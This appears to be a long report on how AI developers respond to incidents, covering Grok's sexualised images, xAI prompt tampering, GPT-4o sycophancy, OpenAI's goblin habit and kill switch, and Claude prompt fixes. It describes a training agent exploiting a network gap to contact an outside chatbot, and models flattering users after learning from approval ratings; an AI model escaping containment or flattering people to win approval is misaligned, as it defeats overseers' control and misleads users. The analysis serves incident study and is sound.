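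Handovers also protect the responders. Checking a classifier's mistakes may mean looking at violent or sexual material for hours, and exhausted people make worse decisions. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, but acknowledges that this reduces the team's capacity. A very small team does not have enough people to do this.

### The Grok image incident

Grok generated the image of two young girls on 28 December 2025, just before the number of images it posted rose sharply. On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's X account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14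 times as many, from 31 December to 8 January. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. On 5 January one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about an image of herself.

X responded in stages.

| Date | What X did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Warned people not to make illegal content with Grok | Everything they could do before |
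| 8 January | Limited image requests to Grok's X account to paying users | Pay, or use X's desktop site, a long press on an image in the X app, or the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | Blocked Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Edit images through a button on X, or use the Grok app and website |

The warning, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), threatened users with consequences but did not change the product. Conger and colleagues found that the limit introduced on 8 January significantly reduced the number of images. But TechSpot reported that it stopped only free users' public requests to the Grok account, so the other ways of making the images still worked. It also let people pay to keep making them, which Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called "an insult and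 totally unacceptable", according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

On 14 January X announced the block on edits for all users, DW reported. X also announced a block on generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal. The next day The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button. A week later Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

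Estimates of the number of sexualised images differ because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, included men and children and covered eleven days. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million to reach the estimate of 3 million.

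The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty. The Center's definition also included swimwear, so some images may show people who had no objection. But both totals leave out images people made privately in the Grok app. Even the lower total averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so each day of delay mattered.

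X could have started by switching off image editing everywhere and restoring it once the safeguards worked. The new editing feature was only ten days old when the first real restriction arrived, so few people can have depended on it. Instead, X began with the steps least disruptive to itself and closed one route at a time. The limit on 8 January was still worth having, like the imperfect prompt edit in the example above, but X should not have waited another six days to restrict paying users and the other routes.

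Outsiders do not know who at X or xAI could have ordered a complete shutdown, or whether anyone proposed it. X had commercial reasons to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. xAI may also have lacked the staff. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. To cover every hour of the week, three people would each have to work 56 hours, with no replacement for anyone who was ill.

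Blocking new images does not remove those already online, so a company also has to find and delete old outputs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such deepfakes still on Grok's platform.

### How regulators responded

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and some countries banned Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), another machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists Malaysia among the countries that imposed bans and notes that some bans ended after new safeguards appeared. A ban gives a company a more immediate reason to act than an investigation, which may not lead to a penalty for years.

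Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January, after Kendall had asked for an update on its next steps "in days not weeks". When X announced its restrictions two days later, Ofcom welcomed them but continued the investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found a flaw, not directly related to the Grok reports, that let some accounts without age checks see pornography on X. X corrected the flaw.

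If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Its powers over standalone chatbots are weaker, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. These chatbots include the Grok app, which X's January restrictions did not cover.

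The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. Vergnolle argues that the EU's Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the incident, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services in advance. X has published three annual assessments, none of which considered Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An assessment that included Grok would have obliged X to consider image editing before the feature's public release, though it would not have guaranteed better safeguards.

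### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a much faster way to stop a model, though only for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay exists because that infrastructure briefly stores each job's permission to run, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It set out its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026.

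An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI wanted central control. During training, an agent exploited a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. Control Room addresses that kind of failure, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act, so it would not shorten a two-hour debate about whether the problem is real.

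Halting a public product disrupts far more people than halting a research job, which inconveniences a few researchers. Halting ChatGPT would cut off many of its billion weekly users, including people in the middle of a conversation about suicide. In the earlier example, a complete halt would interrupt more than 800 harmless conversations for every bad output it prevented. Control Room also stops research models if Control Room itself breaks down. That is sensible for an experimental model, but on a public service a fault in the safety system would then cause a worldwide outage.

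A research job is easy to identify, but a fault in a public model is scattered among conversations that mostly look normal. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI therefore relies more on training, classifiers and later investigation for public models. The investigators, both AI agents and people, can combine evidence from several accounts, but by then the user has already seen the output.

Public products could still use part of the design. X restricted Grok one route at a time, and each time users found another. A switch on the infrastructure that runs the image model could have stopped edits of real people on X, in the app and on the website at once, while leaving Grok's text answers available.

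## Finding the cause

A prompt edit or a rollback can limit harm before anyone knows the cause. Investigators then have to find which part of the product failed. If they correct the wrong part, the fault will return when the temporary measures end.

### Testing one part at a time

A chatbot's answer depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, any information saved from earlier chats, any documents it retrieves, and settings such as how long the model reasons before answering. Classifiers may then block the answer. Investigators have to explain both why the model produced the output and why nothing stopped it. To check a classifier, they can run the saved output through it again and compare the score with the threshold used at the time.

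Explaining the output takes longer. Investigators replay the saved case many times and count the bad answers. They then change one part of the case, keep everything else the same, and replay it to see whether the count changes. They could test the hypothetical chatbot that praises dangerous fasts this way.

| Set-up | Bad answers in 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| Everything as saved | 80 |
| Memory removed | 78 |
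| Retrieved web page removed | 83 |
| System prompt removed | 12 |
| Previous model version, same system prompt | 10 |

Memory and the web page make no clear difference, since counts this close can arise by chance. Removing the system prompt nearly eliminates the bad answers, but the previous model behaves well with the same prompt. The fault therefore comes from the combination of the prompt and the new model, perhaps because the new model takes an instruction to be encouraging more literally. Editing the prompt would be the quickest correction, but a similar instruction from another business could still trigger the fault. If the bad answers had continued at the same rate without the prompt, the weights would be the most likely cause. The team could then replay the case on each earlier version to find where the fault first appeared, and look at what had changed in training.

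Anthropic used a finer version of this test on Claude Code, its programming tool, after users complained in spring 2026 that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's record of its earlier reasoning. The software should have deleted old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but did so at every later turn.
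- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Staff found the fault in the prompt by removing lines and measuring the effect of each removal. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Staff had run a narrower set of tests for weeks before release and found no problem. The deletion bug took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

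### Faults that a replay can miss

Replaying a conversation may not reproduce a bad output if the fault was in the server that ran the model and the replay runs on a correctly configured one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three server faults in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

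Another fault sometimes discarded the most likely next word. It came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had masked. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

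These faults made answers worse but caused no known injury. A server fault could also corrupt medical advice, however, and editing the system prompt would not fix the fault.

### Tracing a habit to a reward signal

When the fault is in the weights, investigators have to work out how training caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually complete investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

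Staff first looked at where the word "goblin" appeared. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI created with a system prompt and training specific to it. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

They then looked at answers to the same training tasks and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them. Finally, they tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused the model's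 own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, as training examples.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it had the habit too, so they added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. A harmful habit, such as praising users' bad decisions, could spread in the same way.

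### The GPT-4o sycophancy incident

In April 2025 OpenAI had to explain a more serious change in a model's personality. It had created many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It ran an A/B test of the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, giving some users different versions and comparing how each group responded. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

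OpenAI released HH, an update to ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

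OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Users therefore had the faulty model for about four days after the release finished, though the prompt edit made it less harmful for the last day or two.

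OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back from HH to GG, a version released in late March. It described GG as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that GG was also sycophantic, and Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could show why HH was more sycophantic, but not why GG was already sycophantic.

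### What probably caused the flattery

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI added that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

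Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose training scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the scores 0.8 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 1.2 points with one change and by 0.4 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4, and training starts to make flattery more likely. Testing each change alone would find nothing wrong. Removing any one of them from the finished update would make the honest answer score higher again, so investigators could blame whichever change they happened to remove first.

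Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff reached a simpler conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since people often like being agreed with. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without one of the changes in either of its explanations. The feedback signal is a plausible main cause, but OpenAI has published much less evidence for it than for the cause of the goblins.

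### Why the review before launch missed it

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. The results of its offline tests, in which a model answers prepared questions before release, generally looked good.

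The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the model's tendency to flatter users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how they used the product, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do better on the test.

OpenAI wrote that some of its hands-on testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result, but OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely than the employees remember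 it.

OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but in its explanations OpenAI did not say who approved the launch or what that person knew about the testers' concerns.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised several changes to its process in May 2025. The public evidence is uneven:

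- It would treat problems such as deception and a faulty personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. That is a real barrier, but it doesn't establish that flattery would stop a public release.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from such tests.
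- It would let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", so it could keep the promise while doing very little.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight. Outsiders could verify this if OpenAI described a launch that testers had stopped despite good metrics.
- It would improve its offline and A/B tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.
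- It would measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's later search of user conversations for violations supports this.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The October addendum compared two versions of the default model, so OpenAI published detailed results for at least one update of this kind.

The best evidence concerns sycophancy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On its offline test, where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

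The offline result could overstate the improvement. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in the test, the model might have learned to satisfy the scorer, much as HH had learned to satisfy users. The figures from real use are more persuasive because they cover ordinary conversations, but OpenAI measured them itself and called them preliminary. A week earlier, Georgetown Law had complained that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its corrections nor arranged independent verification. The system card included some of those details but reported no independent verification.

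OpenAI also kept a promise to let users choose among several personalities. One of these was Nerdy, so this response to the sycophancy incident helped create the goblin problem. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists responses to earlier incidents among the points at which an AI system can go wrong. The removal of Anthropic's December workaround is another example.

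### Blameless post-incident reviews

Companies that run large online services commonly hold a review, often called a postmortem, after a serious outage. In a blameless review, participants assume that their colleagues acted reasonably on the information they had, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. This is partly practical, because an engineer who expects to be punished may leave out the detail that explains the failure. Someone is still responsible for the corrections.

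A review normally asks:

- What happened, and when could someone first have noticed?
- Who was affected, and how badly?
- Which conditions combined to cause the failure?
- Why did testing and monitoring miss it?
- What slowed the response, and what helped?
- What would prevent a repeat, or at least reveal it sooner?

The investigation produces a written account of the timeline, the contributing causes and the corrections. Each correction needs an owner and a deadline, and someone should later check that it worked. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, but compared its May account to "a good outage postmortem". The comparison is fair for the timeline and the discussion of causes. But the account assigns no owners and gives almost no deadlines, which is one reason outsiders struggle to tell whether OpenAI kept its promises.

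A review can fail by stopping at the first cause that seems sufficient. For the GPT-4o incident, that might be the extra feedback signal. Reducing its weight would correct the model but would not explain why OpenAI released an update that its own testers doubted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success by April 2025. The pressure to increase use continued after the incident. In October, Turley warned staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can want more users without wanting to flatter them, but a thorough review would have examined how the desire for more users affected the decision to launch the GPT-4o update.

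Lawsuits can discourage this kind of candour. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. The complaint quotes OpenAI's April statement that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and argues that the company "knew exactly what it was doing". The Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) calls sycophancy a feature designed to draw users into deeper conversations. It quotes the same OpenAI statement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that state investigators have also demanded information about sycophancy.

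OpenAI admits a mistake in its statement, which is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate people. The employees' accounts support a narrower criticism, that OpenAI put good user metrics ahead of its testers' doubts. Courts may need that information to decide whether the company was careless, and keeping every review secret would withhold it from them. Vague statements offer limited protection, since both lawsuits quote the short April statement that Willison found thin. But a lawyer who reads these complaints could reasonably advise a company to write less next time.

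Turri suggests a reporting channel that removes people's identities from reports, so that engineers can describe failures in detail without fear of repercussions. It would work best for faults that several developers might share, such as a reward signal that favours flattery. It would work less well for famous incidents. If a report described an update that users mocked and the company withdrew within days, readers would know which company it was.

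## Correcting behaviour through the system prompt

Retraining the model is the lasting way to correct a fault in its weights, but it is slow. An engineer can edit the system prompt in minutes, and the edit takes effect in every new conversation that uses that prompt. Developers therefore often edit the prompt first, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery.

### What a prompt edit changes

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including the system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. Adding a line to the prompt changes how likely different answers are without changing the model's weights. For example, an instruction in the Codex prompt suppressed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins but did not remove it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted to restore the behaviour.

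Prompt edits work best when the model lacks a fact. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the US president. Without this line, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the model would deny that he was president, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has more recent knowledge. The Opus 4.7 prompt, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), includes a line directing people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed.

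A model can follow a system prompt instruction about a helpline without any new skill. An instruction not to encourage delusions is harder to follow, because the model must first recognise a delusion, and editing the prompt does not give it that skill.

### Standing and conditional instructions

A standing instruction is in the prompt from the first message of every conversation. Software adds a conditional instruction only when it detects a reason to, such as when a classifier warns that a user may be trying to write malware. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, lists six conditional instructions by name but does not include their wording. The names suggest that they cover images, cyberattacks, ethics and intellectual property, among other things.

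Conditional instructions can be stricter than standing ones because they affect fewer people. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a conditional instruction would reach only the 10,094 that the classifier flagged. A standing instruction would reach all one million, including the five harmful ones that the classifier missed, but it would have to be mild enough not to make the harmless ones worse.

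Anthropic can also write the condition into a standing instruction. By 30 October 2026 it had added a section on children's medicines to the Opus 4.7 prompt. The section applies only if the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child and the user is not a healthcare professional asking for work. Claude should then report the dose on the product's label and, if it cannot find the label, give no number from memory. This needs no classifier, because Claude judges whether the condition applies. But a parent who asks for the right dose for "someone who weighs 12 kilos", without mentioning a child, might not trigger the instruction.

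Users may try to forge a conditional instruction. Anthropic attaches its reminder for long conversations to the end of the user's message, where a user could type something similar. The system prompt therefore states that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about any text that encourages it to act against its values.

### The Grok incidents of May and July 2025

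Because a prompt edit takes effect quickly, a bad one can also reach a huge number of users before anyone checks it. xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions for three incidents in the first seven months of 2025. In February the chatbot briefly censored sources that described Musk and Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed the February incident on an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

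At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, until xAI corrected the problem a few hours later. xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company admitted that someone had circumvented its process for reviewing prompt changes, and IT-Online quotes the controls it promised:

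- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such extensive access to the prompt or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

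At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, less than eight weeks after those promises, xAI updated software that supplied instructions to the same account. The update brought back old instructions, and Grok began to post antisemitic and other extremist material. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one of them, "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The Decoder reported that Grok was also supposed to match the tone and context of users' posts, and that it did so even when the posts were extremist.

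The update stayed in place for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, though users could still talk to Grok privately. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's later explanation, since an instruction to match users' tone would make a chatbot more compliant.

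xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior", removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt. Its statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is probably too generous to the model. An instruction to be willing to offend people does not ask for antisemitism, and better training might have kept Grok from producing it. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions to other models.

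### Whether xAI's controls worked

The July incident is the best public evidence of how well xAI kept its May promises, and it is unfavourable. Round-the-clock monitoring should have caught extremist posts on a public account in much less than 16 hours. xAI thanked X users for feedback that helped identify the problem, which suggests that its own monitoring either missed the posts or did not lead to quick action.

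The review xAI promised may not have covered the July update. In May someone edited the prompt itself, but in July the instructions came from code that ran before the bot, and a rule about editing the prompt file would not necessarily have applied to that code. Alternatively, a reviewer may have approved the update without noticing the old instructions. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed it.

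Publishing the prompt has a similar limitation, because the public can comment only on the text that a company uploads. If other software adds instructions later, the model receives a prompt that outsiders have never seen. Publication still helped after the Grok image incident, when it allowed Tech Policy Press to find the line about the words "teenage" and "girl".

xAI called the July incident isolated, which is hard to accept because it was the third in six months to involve the same part of the product. Still, the recurrence does not show that the controls were worthless, since reviewers may have stopped other bad changes that the public never heard about.

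### Tracing instructions through Anthropic's prompts

Anthropic publishes past versions of Claude's system prompts, so outsiders can see when it adds or removes instructions. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do.

The Claude 4 system prompt, from May 2025, included an instruction not to start a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update a few weeks earlier. Breunig (2025) infers that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI's mistake and had no time to retrain its own model. The timing fits, but Claude also tended to flatter, and that alone could have led Anthropic to add the instruction.

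The line was still there in August, in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), a Spanish page that gives the prompt in English. It is absent from the January 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). Breunig theorises that Anthropic uses such lines as "hot-fixes" and drops them once it has corrected the behaviour by training the next model. As evidence, he notes that Claude 4's prompt no longer contained the earlier advice on counting letters, yet the model correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry". A single question is weak evidence, but testing the model without the line is the right way to check.

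Anthropic also reworded its instruction on users' mental health. In August 2025 it told Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of someone who showed signs of mania or psychosis, and to watch for "escalating detachment from reality" even in conversations that began harmlessly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic told Claude to watch for mental health issues more generally and added that reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". The prompt gives no reason for this addition, but Claude may have been treating people who argued with it as unwell, which would mean the first instruction had overcorrected.

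A fault that seems to be gone can reappear in another model. The Opus 4.6 prompt banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the ban for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer overused them. The ban returned in the later prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, this time with the explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous".

Developers can also move a line from the published prompt to unpublished instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it described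 detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but Anthropic could have moved the flattery line in the same way.

### Side effects

An instruction meant to correct one fault can change answers unrelated to that fault. Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. The limits made both that model and the older Opus 4.6 perform worse. Anthropic found that they had hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew them after four days.

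Examples in a prompt can have side effects too. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids drawing well-known characters and gives the example of a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude offered him the same axolotl in almost the same words. He wondered whether the example would make Claude slightly more likely to mention axolotls elsewhere. If it did, Anthropic would have a smaller version of the goblin problem, though deleting the example should fix it.

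### A procedure for changing a prompt

After the Claude Code problem, Anthropic announced tighter controls on prompt changes. It runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, removes lines to measure each line's effect, and has built tools that make changes easier to review. Instructions written for one model should apply only to that model. A change that might make Claude less capable also gets a trial period and a gradual release.

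Adding a named owner and an expiry date to those controls would help. The table shows a possible record for the invented chatbot that encourages dangerous fasts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named person on the model behaviour team |
| Reason | About 2% of replies to questions about long fasts encourage a dangerous one |
| Incident | A link to the incident file and the saved conversations |
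| New text | "Do not encourage long fasts. If the user feels faint, advise them to stop and get medical help." |
| Review | Approval by someone who did not write the text, with advice from a doctor |
| Tests | Questions about fasting, harmless questions about diet, and a broad set of unrelated tasks, each with and without the new text |
| Release | 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all, with a check at each stage |
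| Expiry | After 90 days, or when a new model arrives, whichever comes first |

A later engineer can follow the link to the incident to see what might go wrong if the line is removed. Without the link, people tend to leave old instructions alone because nobody remembers what they are for.

Removing one line at a time shows what each line contributes, but it can mislead when two lines have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot gives 2 dangerous answers to 1,000 questions about fasting. Without the sentence on long fasts it gives 3, and without the sentence on feeling faint it gives 2, so neither seems to matter. Without both it gives 20. Staff should therefore also test removing related lines together before deleting any of them.

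A gradual release conflicts with the need to act quickly. If people are receiving dangerous advice, the company can release the edit to everyone after a brief review and run the full tests over the next few days. The edit still needs a second person's approval, because approval takes only a few minutes and xAI's incidents show that an unreviewed change can do harm.

When an instruction reaches its expiry date, staff should test the model without it and delete it only if the model still behaves well. Deleting it automatically could bring the fault back. Once staff retire an instruction, they should also remove it from any code that could restore it. xAI had stopped using the instructions that caused the July incident but had left them in its software.

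A company also needs to check the prompt the model actually receives. Software could compare the assembled prompt with the approved version just before release and block any unapproved difference. This check might have stopped both the May edit and the July update, if the people making the changes could not bypass it.

### Where prompt edits fall short

Anthropic's updates to the Claude app's system prompt do not apply to its API, which other businesses use to build on the model with their own prompts. If Anthropic corrected a fault only through the app's prompt, another company's diet chatbot built on the same model would still have the fault. Anthropic could suggest wording to that company, but the company might ignore it or combine it with an instruction that cancels it out.

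Instructions can also conflict within one prompt. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had added an instruction to the Opus 4.7 prompt to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". The prompt still includes advice to give shorter replies if a conversation "feels risky or off". When a conversation feels off but poses no specific danger, Claude has to decide how much weight to give each instruction, and its decision may vary between conversations.

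Every addition makes such conflicts more likely and takes up space. Breunig put Claude 4's full prompt at about 23,000 tokens, more than 11% of the text the model could consider at once.

Instructions can lose their effect as a conversation grows. Anthropic's reminder for long conversations is meant to help Claude keep following its instructions, which implies that the opening prompt is not always enough. Willison reported that, since Claude Opus 4.8, businesses that use the API can add system instructions partway through a conversation. This lets them repeat an important rule near the point where it matters, but they have to know when to do it, and someone who slips gradually into a delusion may give no obvious signal.

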